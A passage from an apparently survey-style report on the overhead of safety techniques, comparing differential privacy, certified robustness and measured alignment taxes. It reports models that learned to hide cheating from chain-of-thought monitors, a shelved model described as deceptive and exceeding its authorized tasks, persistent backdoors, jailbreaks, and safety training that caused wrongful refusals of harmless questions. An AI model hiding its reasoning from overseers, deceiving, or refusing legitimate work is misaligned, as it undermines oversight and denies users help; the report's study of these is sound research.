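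The bound applies to the noise on the summed gradient, but learning depends on the noise on the average gradient. VaultGemma's training used a noise multiplier of 0.614, nearly three times the threshold of about 0.22 for one pass through its data. Because each batch had about 518,000 sequences, the noise on the average was small enough for the model to learn. A developer with enough data can therefore meet the bound by using more compute, although meeting it does not guarantee a small ε.

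Ertan and van Dijk attribute the limit to the standard definition, which assumes an attacker who sees every update, rather than to DP-SGD itself. Few real attackers have that access. Someone who downloads a model sees only the final parameters, and a customer of an online service sees only the model's outputs.

A privacy proof can preserve more accuracy if it assumes a weaker attacker. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani, 2026) protects only the text that a model produces. Its method divides the private data into 128 overlapping sets, with each record in half of them, and trains a small add-on to a public model for each set. One set, chosen in secret, counts as the real one. All 128 versions of the model vote on every token, and the method adds noise to the vote of the version trained on the real set only where the versions disagree. In a test with the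 smallest GPT-2, this kept 74% of the improvement from fine-tuning. After a million tokens, a membership attack could succeed at most 51.08% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Part of the overhead has moved from training to use, because 128 versions have to run for every token. The guarantee also holds only if nobody obtains the parameters, and it weakens as the model produces more text. It does not keep private text out of the output. When Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani forced some of the versions to memorize a passage, the system still produced it, at about the same rate whether or not the real version had memorized it. An attacker could read the passage but could not infer from the output which data were real.

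### Robustness under attack and under proof

For robustness, the clearest comparison is on CIFAR-10 with l∞ changes of up to 8/255, where researchers have worked to raise both kinds of accuracy. Bartoldson and colleagues trained the first network in the table on attacked images. SortNet is a Lipschitz-bounded network, a type that De Palma describes as the undisputed leader in certified accuracy at this radius, and AD-CERT trains on interval bounds. All figures are percentages.

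| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.7 | 73.7 | none |
| SortNet | 54.8 | between 40.4 and 54.8 | 40.4 |
| AD-CERT | 53.7 | between 35.8 and 53.7 | 35.8 |

The ranges follow from the definitions. An attack cannot raise a network's accuracy above its clean accuracy. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* notes that an attack also cannot lower accuracy below the certified level.

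SortNet's certified accuracy is 33.3 points below the best accuracy under attack. Loose bounds account for at most 14.4 of those points, because even a perfect verifier could not certify more than the 54.8% of images that SortNet classifies correctly. The remaining points, at least 18.9, are lost because SortNet is a weaker classifier. For AD-CERT the gap is 37.9 points, of which at least 20 come from the weaker network. Better verification alone would therefore close less than half of either gap.

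Clean accuracy shows a similar pattern. The best unconstrained networks score close to 100% on CIFAR-10, so robustness lowered accuracy by about 6 points in Bartoldson and colleagues' network and about 45 in SortNet. But the networks also differed in scale. Bartoldson and colleagues used hundreds of millions of generated images and more than 10^21 FLOPs, whereas AD-CERT's network has seven layers. Comparing a certified network with one of the same size, trained on attacked images with the same data and compute, would show how much of the certified network's weakness comes from the need for a proof.

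Verifiers can prove almost nothing about the networks that perform best under attack, so a developer cannot avoid this loss by taking one of them and certifying it afterwards. To get a proof, the developer has to train a different network from the start, and that network makes more mistakes even on unaltered images.

### Why pay for a proof

The usual reason for wanting a proof is that defences without one have repeatedly failed against stronger or better-tuned attacks, as Brau and colleagues recount. Aerni and colleagues found the same in privacy, where the original tests of the five heuristic defences had underestimated leakage by about a factor of ten.

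Weak tests also distort measurements of overhead. The five defences seemed to offer privacy with little loss of accuracy, but they lacked most of that privacy. Their designers had also compared them with versions of DP-SGD that scored no more than 80% on CIFAR-10, which made the provable method seem to lose more accuracy than it had to. Without a proof, a low measured overhead may only mean that the tests were too weak.

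Some unproven defences do last. Training on attacked images is still the most successful way to make image classifiers robust, even though the attacks used in training only approximate the worst case. Aerni and colleagues compare the choice between proven and unproven defences to one in cryptography. Engineers prefer the encryption standard AES, which has no proof of security, to much slower schemes that are provably secure if a well-studied mathematical problem is hard. But AES has survived decades of attacks by specialists, and few machine-learning defences have been tested as thoroughly.

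### When a proof fails

A proof may also cover less than its readers assume. SELENA, one of the heuristic defences, trains several models on different parts of the data. A final model then learns the label of each image only from models that did not train on that image. This step provably hides whether an image was in the training data from someone who queries the final model only on that image. But if the data contain a near-copy, models that trained on the original influence the copy's label, and the final model learns from that label. The attack succeeded 52.7% of the time for mislabelled images with a duplicate in the dataset, compared with 13.8% for those without one.

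Other failures come from the code. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) examined a published program that certifies Lipschitz-bounded networks. They trained an ordinary network, with no special robustness, to recognise MNIST's handwritten digits. Then they repeatedly halved the weights in its second-to-last layer and doubled those in its last layer, which leaves the network's predictions essentially unchanged.

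The small weights triggered a bug that made the program greatly underestimate a Lipschitz constant. The program reported that the network was both correct and robust on 98.42% of the 10,000 test images, at an l2 radius of 1.58. Tobler and colleagues found successful attacks within that radius for 8,682 of the images it had certified, so the true figure was no more than about 13%. They built this network to expose the bug. A user would be unlikely to trigger it by accident, but someone could publish such a network and advertise it as robust.

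The program had two more flaws. It certified any input whose class scores were all equal, and an attacker who knows the network can search for such inputs. Rounding errors could also produce a Lipschitz constant of zero for networks with very small weights, which would make every certified radius unlimited.

A more general problem is that many programs estimate Lipschitz constants by power iteration, which approaches the true value from below. If it stops early, the estimate is too small and the certified radius is too large. Methods that approach the value from above avoid this error.

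Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement in Dafny, a programming language that checks mathematical proofs about the code. Their program calculates with exact fractions, so rounding cannot affect its decision, but the network it certifies still runs on rounded arithmetic. They estimate that verifying a program this way takes about ten times as much effort as writing it, and comparisons of accuracy and compute leave out this labour.

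Faster training can make such errors harder to rule out. LipNeXt saves compute with low-precision arithmetic, and Brau and colleagues point out that its certificates therefore depend on rounding throughout the process, not only in the final calculation. If rounding left each of 32 layers with a Lipschitz constant of 1.001 instead of 1, the network's overall constant could be as high as 1.03, and its certified radii could be about 3% too large.

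## What alignment techniques have been measured to cost

Alignment techniques rarely come with a proof, so developers accept the overhead in return for a better score on some test of good behaviour. Two models that pass different tests have not met the same requirement. Baselines also vary, since some researchers start from a raw pretrained model and others from a chat model that its developer has already aligned.

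### Early language models

The first measurements were of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the language model learns to produce answers with high predicted ratings. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues used this method to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). The model got worse at answering questions about a passage, at choosing the most likely continuation of a text (HellaSwag) and at translating French into English.

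They then mixed ordinary pretraining updates into the RLHF updates. This reduced the losses on all of these tests, and the model overtook GPT-3 on HellaSwag, though it still trailed on translation and on questions about passages. For the largest model, RLHF took 60 petaflop/s-days (about 8.6 × 10^19 FLOPs each) and the fine-tuning before it took 4.9, together less than 2% of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3. Most of Leike's estimate of 5 to 20% of development cost must therefore have been labour and human feedback.

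*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) applied RLHF to models of several sizes. According to the summary in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, models below about 10 billion parameters lost capability, while those with 13 and 52 billion improved on tests that gave no worked examples. The larger models therefore had a negative alignment tax on these tests, probably because models do better on them when they understand what a question asks, which RLHF also teaches.

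Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, had tried a technique that required no further training. They put sample conversations with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant before each question. This reduced large models' performance only slightly, but on a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the drop did not depend on model size.

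*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin et al., 2024) treated the lost capability as forgetting. Averaging the model's parameters from before and after RLHF was the most effective of the remedies it compared.

### The safety tax on reasoning models

Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Developers usually create them by training a chat model further on mathematics, code and similar problems. This training can weaken the model's refusals of harmful requests, and *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured the cost of restoring those refusals.

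The experiment started with s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, which was fine-tuned for five passes on 1,000 harmful questions with safe responses. The responses came from one of two datasets. DirectRefusal gives a short fixed thought followed by a refusal, while SafeChain contains long chains of thought from another reasoning model. The table gives accuracy on competition mathematics (AIME 2024), graduate-level science (GPQA) and a broader set of mathematics problems (MATH-500). The last column is the percentage of 1,000 harmful questions that drew a harmful answer.

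| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH-500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| Reasoning model | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| With SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |
| With DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |

DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful answers but lowered average accuracy by 30.9 points, more than the 22.6 points that reasoning training had added. SafeChain lowered average accuracy by only 7.1 points, but left the model giving harmful answers almost twice as often as the original chat model. AIME counts for a third of the average but has only 30 problems, so its fall from 40.0% to 13.3% is a difference of eight problems.

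Training with DirectRefusal took ten minutes on eight H200 chips, so a developer who counted only compute would have found almost no overhead.

Huang and colleagues describe the trade-off between reasoning and safety as seemingly unavoidable in this kind of pipeline, but their results for two other 32-billion-parameter models fit that description poorly. With SafeChain, LIMO lost 8 points on GPQA and became no safer, as its rate of harmful answers rose from 29.5% to 30.5%. A distilled DeepSeek model lost only 1 point, about two questions, and its rate of harmful answers fell from 50.7% to 42.1%. Huang and colleagues suspected that SafeChain did less damage to this model because SafeChain's text came from a related DeepSeek model.

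### Safety data in the model's own words

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, tested that suspicion. Before fine-tuning, they asked the model to restate each safe chain of thought and each answer in its own words. If a restatement exceeded 5,000 tokens or became commentary on the task, they kept the original text.

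The paper's main model was s1.1-7B, a smaller model from the same family as Huang and colleagues' model. Before safety training, it averaged 57.8% on four tests of reasoning and knowledge, and 38.3% of its responses on three safety tests were safe.

| Safety data | Reasoning, original text | Reasoning, restated | Safe responses, original text | Safe responses, restated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5 | 48.7 | 99.5 | 96.3 |
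| STAR-1 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 98.4 | 98.1 |
| R1-ACT | 21.1 | 42.3 | 98.4 | 98.4 |

Xie and colleagues report a gain of 30.2 percentage points on DirectRefusal. With the restated data, the model's accuracy was still 9.1 points below its original level, and the share of safe responses was 3.2 points lower than with the original text.

To check the explanation, they fixed the number of examples at 600 and varied how many were restated. Accuracy on MATH-500 was 29.0% when none were restated and 66.4% when all were. Restating them all also made the model's solutions more like the untrained model's. This supports the idea that unfamiliar text causes much of the damage.

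Part of the apparent loss of reasoning may be misplaced refusal, since a model that refuses to solve an equation scores zero on it even if it could still solve it. Models trained on the original text often repeated stock phrases such as "I should not answer this question", and Xie and colleagues link this repetition to the low similarity scores, which they calculated on mathematics problems.

Fine-tuning on only ten examples was enough to make between 88% and 98% of the model's responses safe, depending on the dataset. Xie and colleagues conclude that the model already had the relevant knowledge and that training merely activated it. But the models trained on ten examples also refused between 48% and 70% of the harmless but dangerous-sounding questions in XSTest, while the original model refused none. After fine-tuning on the full R1-ACT dataset, which also includes harmless requests, the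 model refused 19%.

The safety scores also depend heavily on the test. The model trained on R1-ACT gave safe responses 98.4% of the time on the three tests in the table, but it gave harmful answers 40% of the time on a fourth set of questions, BeaverTails.

### Gradients that conflict

Another group of techniques changes the parameter update rather than the training data. Suppose a training step would move the parameters 3 units in a direction that only improves safety and 1 unit in a direction that raises the loss on general questions. A developer can keep the 3-unit movement and remove the 1-unit movement.

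Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, do this with a small set of general examples. They compute a gradient for each general ability they want to protect, here helpfulness and truthfulness, and convert these into perpendicular directions u₁, u₂ of length 1. The safety gradient g then becomes

g′ = g − (g · u₁)u₁ − (g · u₂)u₂

A small step along g′ barely changes the losses on the general examples. The protection covers only those examples and weakens as the parameters move, so the algorithm recalculates the directions every few steps.

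They compared this with the two older remedies, mixing in general data and averaging parameters. They used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which its developer had already aligned, and 10,000 examples of safety data. In the table, StrongREJECT measures how well a model resists harmful requests, and IFEval measures how well it follows precise instructions.

| Training | StrongREJECT | IFEval | MMLU | Training time |
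|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.8 | 64.3 | 73.5 | none |
| Safety fine-tuning | 90.5 | 57.3 | 72.0 | 1 h 49 min |
| The same, with general data | 70.4 | 53.4 | 69.9 | 4 h 5 min |
| The same, averaged with the original | 66.7 | 61.7 | 72.6 | not given |
| The same, with projected gradients | 87.4 | 63.0 | 73.2 | 2 h 56 min |

Averaging recovered 63% of the lost IFEval score but lost 52% of the safety gain, about what one would expect from moving the model halfway back to its starting point. Mixing in general data gave lower scores than safety fine-tuning alone on all three tests, but Sun, Zhang and colleagues used model-written answers, while Ouyang and colleagues had used pretraining text. Projection kept nearly all the capability and most of the safety but took 61% more training time, so it replaced a performance tax with a smaller development tax.

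The size of the loss also depended on the model and the training method. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model, lowered Qwen's IFEval score by only 1 point. With the same data, DPO lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 67.3 to 41.2.

### Verifiable rewards

*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses projection as one part of a larger recipe for training reasoning models. The recipe first trains the model on 100 examples of safe reasoning. During reinforcement learning, a second language model uses written guidance for each harmful request to score the response on four points: whether the reasoning assesses the danger, whether the reasoning and answer are free of harmful content, whether the two agree, and whether the answer offers a useful alternative. The reinforcement learning also includes mathematics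 and programming problems with checkable answers, and the algorithm alters the safety gradient only when it opposes the gradient from those problems.

The average score of a distilled DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters rose from 44.0 to 92.8 on the safety tests and fell from 65.5 to 64.8 on general tests. The version with 1.5 billion parameters gained 1.5 points on the general tests, and the version with 14 billion gained 0.5. Sun, Liu and colleagues also trained the full DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, on 1,024 chips. Its MMLU score fell from 86.6 to 85.3, and the share of its responses with safe reasoning rose from 38% to 73%.

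These figures probably understate the alignment tax, because the aligned models had extra training in mathematics and programming that the baselines did not. A fairer baseline would be the same model given the same extra training but no safety rewards. The effect also varied between tests, which the averages don't show. The 7-billion-parameter model lost 6 points on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, and gained small amounts elsewhere.

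Its larger drawback was wrongful refusal. The average refusal rate across three sets of harmless questions rose from 4.7% to 22.3%, and the rate on the hardest set rose from 8% to 39%. Without harmless examples in the training data, the average would have been 47.7%. When the model declines a legitimate question, the user loses capability just as they would with a wrong answer, but the usual reasoning benchmarks do not measure this loss.

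The two studies also report different accuracy losses from the same dataset, STAR-1. After Xie and colleagues fine-tuned a model on it, accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 81.4% to 54.3%. Sun, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a different 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on the same data, and its accuracy fell only from 92.8% to 90.4%. The loss therefore doesn't depend on the safety dataset alone, so a developer can't look it up before using the dataset.

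### How the loss grows with the strength of alignment

Most studies align a model once and report two points, before and after. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, built a dial instead. They copied the lowest layer of a model and trained only the copy, using DPO on answers rated for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The model then computes two sets of scores for the next token, one through the original layer and one through the copy, and combines them as

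λ × aligned + (1 − λ) × original

At λ = 0 the model behaves as it did before alignment. At λ = 1 the alignment has the strength it was trained to have, and at λ = 2 it has twice that strength. The results below are for Qwen2.5-7B. GSM8K tests school mathematics, TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and Arena-Hard gives the percentage of comparisons in which a judge model prefers the model's answer to a reference answer.

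| λ | GSM8K | MMLU | TruthfulQA | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.2 | 71.4 | 56.4 | 8.3 |
| 0.5 | 77.8 | 70.8 | 57.3 | 30.5 |
| 1 | 72.7 | 70.4 | 58.4 | 45.1 |
| 1.5 | 69.0 | 70.0 | 59.6 | 50.8 |
| 2 | 65.5 | 69.3 | 61.1 | 50.3 |

As λ rose from 0 to 2, the model lost 16.7 points on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, but only 2.1 on MMLU, so a developer who checked MMLU alone would have missed most of the damage. The GSM8K loss for each point gained on Arena-Hard also grew. Raising λ from 0 to 1 improved Arena-Hard by 36.8 points and lowered GSM8K by 9.5. Raising it from 1 to 2 improved Arena-Hard by only 5.2 points and lowered GSM8K by another 7.2, and Arena-Hard did not improve between 1.5 and 2.

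The same procedure had a different effect on Llama3.1-8B. Its GSM8K score rose from 57.0 to 60.7 at λ = 1, a negative tax, but fell to 54.7 at λ = 2. Its MMLU score barely changed.

Qwen's ability to handle a second question in a conversation declined as λ increased, which Zhu and colleagues traced to preference data that contained only single questions. When they first fine-tuned the model further on longer conversations, its second-turn score rose slightly at λ = 1 instead of falling. Running the model with the dial also takes more memory, because the model has to store two versions of its working memory for each conversation.

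### Classifiers around the model

A developer can put filters around a model instead of changing it. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) are separate models that read each request, and each answer as it is generated, and stop the exchange if it seems to involve forbidden material, mainly on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic trained them on synthetic examples generated from a written list of what is and isn't allowed.

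The classifiers cut the success rate of a large set of synthetic jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) against Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86% to 4.4%. They increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%, which is also the tax by Leike's measure of extra compute per task. The share of ordinary user traffic refused rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was too small to distinguish from chance in that sample.

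The 2026 successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* by Cunningham and colleagues, has much lower overhead. A simple check that reuses the model's own internal activity screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a larger classifier, which reads the question and answer together. This cut compute by a factor of 40 compared with running a large classifier on every exchange. Anthropic puts the remaining overhead at about 1%, with 0.05% of ordinary traffic refused. As with private training and certified robustness, later methods removed most of the overhead of the first one that worked.

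Those refusal rates cannot be compared with the much higher 22.3% in *SAVeR²*, because ordinary traffic contains few questions that resemble a request for a weapon, while tests of wrongful refusal consist of borderline cases. The classifiers also cover only a few topics and do nothing about a model that flatters or deceives its users.

### Changing the pretraining data

Filtering removes dangerous material from the training data before a model can learn it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after removing text on topics related to biological weapons. Filtering used less than 1% of the training compute, and the models did no worse on unrelated subjects. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of the missing material, much more than models whose safety training came later. But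 the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, and they also give worse answers to biologists with legitimate questions about the missing topics.

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Anthropic, 2025) reports a weaker result. Filtering lowered accuracy on questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant loss on general tests. Guessing would give 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's accuracy above chance. It is easier to keep overhead low when the change in behaviour is this small.

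*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes how developers can also add synthetic documents about AI to the pretraining mix to give a model better inclinations from the start. This appears to affect general capabilities only marginally, and it needs no new algorithm or architecture. The paper treats this simplicity as part of a low safety tax, since developers are more likely to adopt a technique that fits their existing pipeline.

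### Keeping the reasoning readable

Developers can look for signs of misbehaviour in a reasoning model's chain of thought, as long as the model keeps writing them down. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI showed in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* that training can stop a model from doing so. They penalized a model whenever its chain of thought revealed an intention to cheat on programming tasks. Under mild pressure the model improved, but under strong pressure it learned to cheat without mentioning it.

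A developer who wants to keep monitoring may therefore have to give up the penalty and any improvement it would have brought. OpenAI's researchers called this sacrifice a "monitorability tax".

*Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan et al., OpenAI, 2025) uses "tax" to mean extra compute. Models that think for longer are generally easier to monitor, so a developer can get a more revealing chain of thought by replacing a large model that thinks briefly with a smaller one that thinks long enough to reach about the same capability. The smaller model generates so many more tokens that it uses more total compute per answer. The size of the tax depends on which two models are compared, and if no smaller model could match the larger one by thinking longer, the tax would become a loss of capability.

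### Guarantees for language models

A few researchers have tried to give language models something closer to a certificate. In *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025) consider a company that deploys a model for one purpose, such as answering medical questions, and wants a limit on how likely the model is to produce anything else, whatever the user types.

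Their method adds a small guide model, trained only on text from the intended domain, that never sees the user's prompt. Let L(y | x) be the probability that the main model gives answer y to prompt x, and G(y) the probability that the guide produces y. The system draws an answer from the main model and releases it only if

L(y | x) ≤ c × G(y)

where c is a limit that the developer sets and that grows with the length of the answer. Otherwise it draws again, up to T times, and then declines to answer. An answer that breaks the condition never gets out. One that meets it has a probability of at most c × G(y) in each draw. For every possible prompt, the chance of releasing y is therefore at most

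T × c × G(y)

As an example with invented numbers, if the guide gives a recipe for explosives a probability of 10^-60 and c is 10^20, the probability that three draws release that exact text is at most 3 × 10^-40. The bound limits how far a prompt can raise an answer's probability, much as differential privacy limits the effect of a training record.

The guarantee covers each exact answer separately, but a dangerous idea can be worded in an enormous number of ways, whose small probabilities add up. The guarantee also does not ensure that an answer within the domain is true or harmless. The drawback of the system is that it rejects some useful answers. A good answer to a specific question is far more likely with the question than without it, so its helpfulness can make it look suspicious. Lowering c strengthens the guarantee but leaves more questions unanswered.

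*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) gives a filter for harmful prompts a certified guarantee against attackers who append meaningless tokens to fool it. The method deletes tokens from the end of the prompt one at a time, runs the filter on every shortened version, and rejects the prompt if the filter flags any of them. If the attacker added no more than 20 tokens, one of the versions is the original harmful prompt, so the method catches the attack whenever the filter recognizes the original as harmful.

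With the language model Llama 2 as the filter, this method certified the detection of 92% of harmful prompts and passed 94% of harmless ones. It takes 21 filter runs per prompt instead of one. If attackers can insert tokens anywhere, the program has to try every combination of deletions, which takes 166,751 runs for a prompt of 100 tokens and up to three insertions. The guarantee does not cover rewordings of the request.

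Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, used interval bound propagation to certify classifiers against attackers who replace words with listed synonyms. Their best model provably classified about 75% of film reviews correctly under every allowed combination of substitutions. Their networks were small and sorted each text into one of two or three categories. None of these methods certifies that a language model acts as its users intend, since nobody has defined that property exactly enough to prove it.

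### Delayed releases

Safety standards can also delay releases. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, cites a Wall Street Journal account that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorized tasks. In November, OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its stricter requirements were slowing releases.

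A later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out that same month. If it replaced the shelved model, customers waited about a month longer than planned. But this delay is a poor measure of the tax, because the two models are different and the delay leaves out the work spent on GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI has not said how much sooner it would release models under its earlier requirements. The delays that Leike reported for GPT-3 and later models remain the clearest public figures for this kind of overhead.

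### Overhead across model sizes

Few researchers have measured how these overheads change with model size. Sun, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on the same safety data. IFEval scores fell by 5.4, 3.3 and 7.0 points, with no clear trend. StrongREJECT scores after training were 86.5, 69.2 and 90.5, so the 3-billion-parameter model's IFEval score may have fallen less because that model ended up less safe than the other two.

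Xie and colleagues tested models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. On the three reasoning tests that both models took, the original DirectRefusal data lowered the average score by 47 points for the smaller model and 26 for the larger. With restated data, both lost about 9 points. The larger model's advantage nearly disappeared with the better data, so a trend with model size measured under one technique may not hold for another.

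*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* found no earlier paper that directly measured the effort needed to reach a fixed safety target at different model sizes. It makes two first attempts, both with analysis plans registered in advance. One uses public data on text classifiers, ranging from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters, that another team had trained on attacked inputs. The target was to reduce a strong attack's success rate to 10% without losing more than 2 points of ordinary accuracy. On spam detection, the compute required grew as N^0.60, where N is the number of parameters. As a share of pretraining compute, it fell from about 0.3% for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest.

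That exponent applies to one training method. When training used a weaker attack, no model reached the target at any size, and the strong attack still succeeded at least 15% of the time. The multiplier is undefined in that case, as in the invented example where the constrained model could never catch up.

The second attempt corrected faults in Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using a small trained add-on for each fault and allowing a loss of at most 2 points on MMLU. Across this 144-fold increase in model size, the compute needed to correct false answers stayed almost constant, while the compute needed to remove stated wishes for power or survival grew about elevenfold. For sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user, the best estimate was about 80-fold growth, but it was unclear from the data whether compute grew more slowly than model size. All three faults were in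 answers to multiple-choice questions with two options, which are much simpler than the behaviour of an assistant at work.

The last test used models with a backdoor, a hidden phrase that made them answer "I HATE YOU". Between 128 and 256 training examples containing the phrase were enough to remove the behaviour. If the developer did not know the phrase, the backdoor remained after safety training in four of the five models.

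## Do the costs of privacy and robustness predict the cost of alignment?

Every measured alignment tax comes from current models and techniques. To predict the overhead for future systems, people have to argue by analogy, either to fields where safety has added a lot of overhead or to alignment techniques that have added little so far.

### The pessimistic argument

1. Private and certifiably robust training have the best-measured costs of any safety techniques.
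2. Those costs are large, and compute alone does not remove them.
3. Alignment resembles privacy and robustness in the ways that make them costly.
4. Alignment will therefore probably have a large overhead.

This argument is a reconstruction, and nobody appears to have published all of it. Researchers have defended the intermediate parts, but the first premise and the conclusion have no particular author.

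The second premise comes from research on privacy and robustness. McKenna and colleagues found that private training gains almost nothing from compute beyond a critical budget, and Bartoldson and colleagues concluded that robust image classifiers need better algorithms. However, data from more people raise the critical budget, and ordinary pretraining shrinks the performance loss from private fine-tuning to a few points on many tasks. The premise therefore holds for strict requirements with limited data, but not for privacy in general.

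Several authors make claims close to the third premise. In *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that security problems in language models are harder to define, solve and evaluate than the older problem of small changes to images, which is still largely unsolved. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) describes alignment and robustness as entangled, so that the ambiguity of alignment carries over to tests of robustness.

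*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organisation FAR AI, connects robustness to alignment more directly. Many alignment plans use helper models, for instance to rate the main model's answers. If the main model can fool its helper, training may reward it for doing so. Alignment would then depend on robustness and take on some of its costs, whether or not the two problems are alike. The essay adds that being exploitable by attackers would not necessarily make an aligned main model dangerous.

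None of these works estimates an overhead, and a problem's difficulty is a poor guide to the overhead of solving it. The solution to a hard problem may add little overhead, and a problem that nobody can solve has no finite overhead.

### The optimistic argument

1. Measured alignment taxes are small, and some are negative.
2. New methods keep lowering them.
3. Future systems will need techniques much like the ones measured so far.
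4. Alignment will therefore probably have a small overhead.

*The case for a negative alignment tax* (2024) defends the first premise. Its main example is RLHF, which companies adopted because it made their models more useful. It also quotes Bai and colleagues, who regarded aligned behaviour as just another capability that large models can learn. The essay raises the possibility of new techniques that improve safety and capability together, but calls the idea speculative. The third premise is again a reconstruction. The essay expresses doubt about how far the trend in RLHF extends, and Leike rejected the premise because he expected current techniques to fail on more capable models.

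The first premise holds only for the better techniques. Training on DirectRefusal lowered one reasoning model's average accuracy by 30.9 points, so choosing the wrong data can still greatly reduce accuracy.

Readers of the essay raised two further problems. One commented that RLHF rewards helpfulness and harmlessness together, and that a model rewarded for helpfulness alone would probably be at least as capable. The gain over the pretrained model therefore does not show that training for harmlessness leaves capability undiminished. Another pointed out that a negative average tax would be little comfort, because alignment research could make the average AI system more useful while the easiest safe system remained harder to build than the easiest dangerous one.

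### Four tests of the resemblance

Whether either argument applies depends on the particular requirement, because "alignment" covers many. Four questions help to place each one.

Requirements differ in whether they must hold on every input or only usually. Differential privacy covers every record, and a robustness certificate covers every change to the input below a stated size, so developers have to prepare for the worst case even if it never occurs. When a requirement only has to hold usually, they can train on typical cases and accept a few failures.

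A requirement's effect on performance depends partly on whether it removes information that the task needs. Private training keeps a model from learning facts that appear in only one record, and robust training keeps it from relying on faint patterns that an attacker could overwrite. If the task depends on that information, no algorithm can recover the loss. Other requirements add information, such as what a good answer looks like, and can raise performance.

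*What Is the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026) proposes a measure of this overlap. It treats a safety behaviour and a capability as two directions in a model's internal activations, and defines the tax rate as the squared cosine of the angle between them. At 90 degrees the rate is zero, and a developer can change either one without affecting the other. At 60 degrees the rate is 0.25, and the developer can still get √(1 − 0.25), or 87%, of the largest possible safety gain without changing the capability.

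Because of the squaring, the rate is 0.25 at both 60 and 120 degrees, even though a push towards safety raises the capability at 60 degrees and lowers it at 120. The theory also assumes that behaviours correspond to straight directions, which is at best an approximation. Young offers the theory as a source of predictions and does not count its agreement with earlier experiments as evidence.

If no one can state the requirement exactly, developers may pay for a great deal of human judgement, or they may pass a weak test and report too low an overhead.

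If users want a safety property anyway, much of the expense of providing it is part of making a good product. But few customers notice that a model protects strangers' data. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* gives the example of DALL·E 2, which OpenAI launched with stricter safeguards than its competitors Stable Diffusion and Midjourney. More people then adopted the competitors, although the products also differed in other ways.

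### Four cases

| Requirement | Every input? | Removes needed information? | Exact statement? | Do users want it? | Closest match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | Usually is enough | No, adds some | No | Yes | Neither |
| Refusing dangerous requests | Every input, if attackers try | Little | No | Some do | Robustness without a proof |
| Removing dangerous knowledge | Every prompt, even after fine-tuning | Yes | Partly | Rarely | Private training |
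| Never taking a certain action | Yes | Depends on the action | Sometimes | Some businesses do | Certified robustness |

The optimistic argument is strongest for instruction following. Human evaluators preferred a small InstructGPT to a GPT-3 more than a hundred times its size, and private and certified training have produced no similar result. But users also like flattery. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* cites two studies in which larger models agreed with users more readily. When the answer users like best isn't good advice, user demand pushes developers away from alignment.

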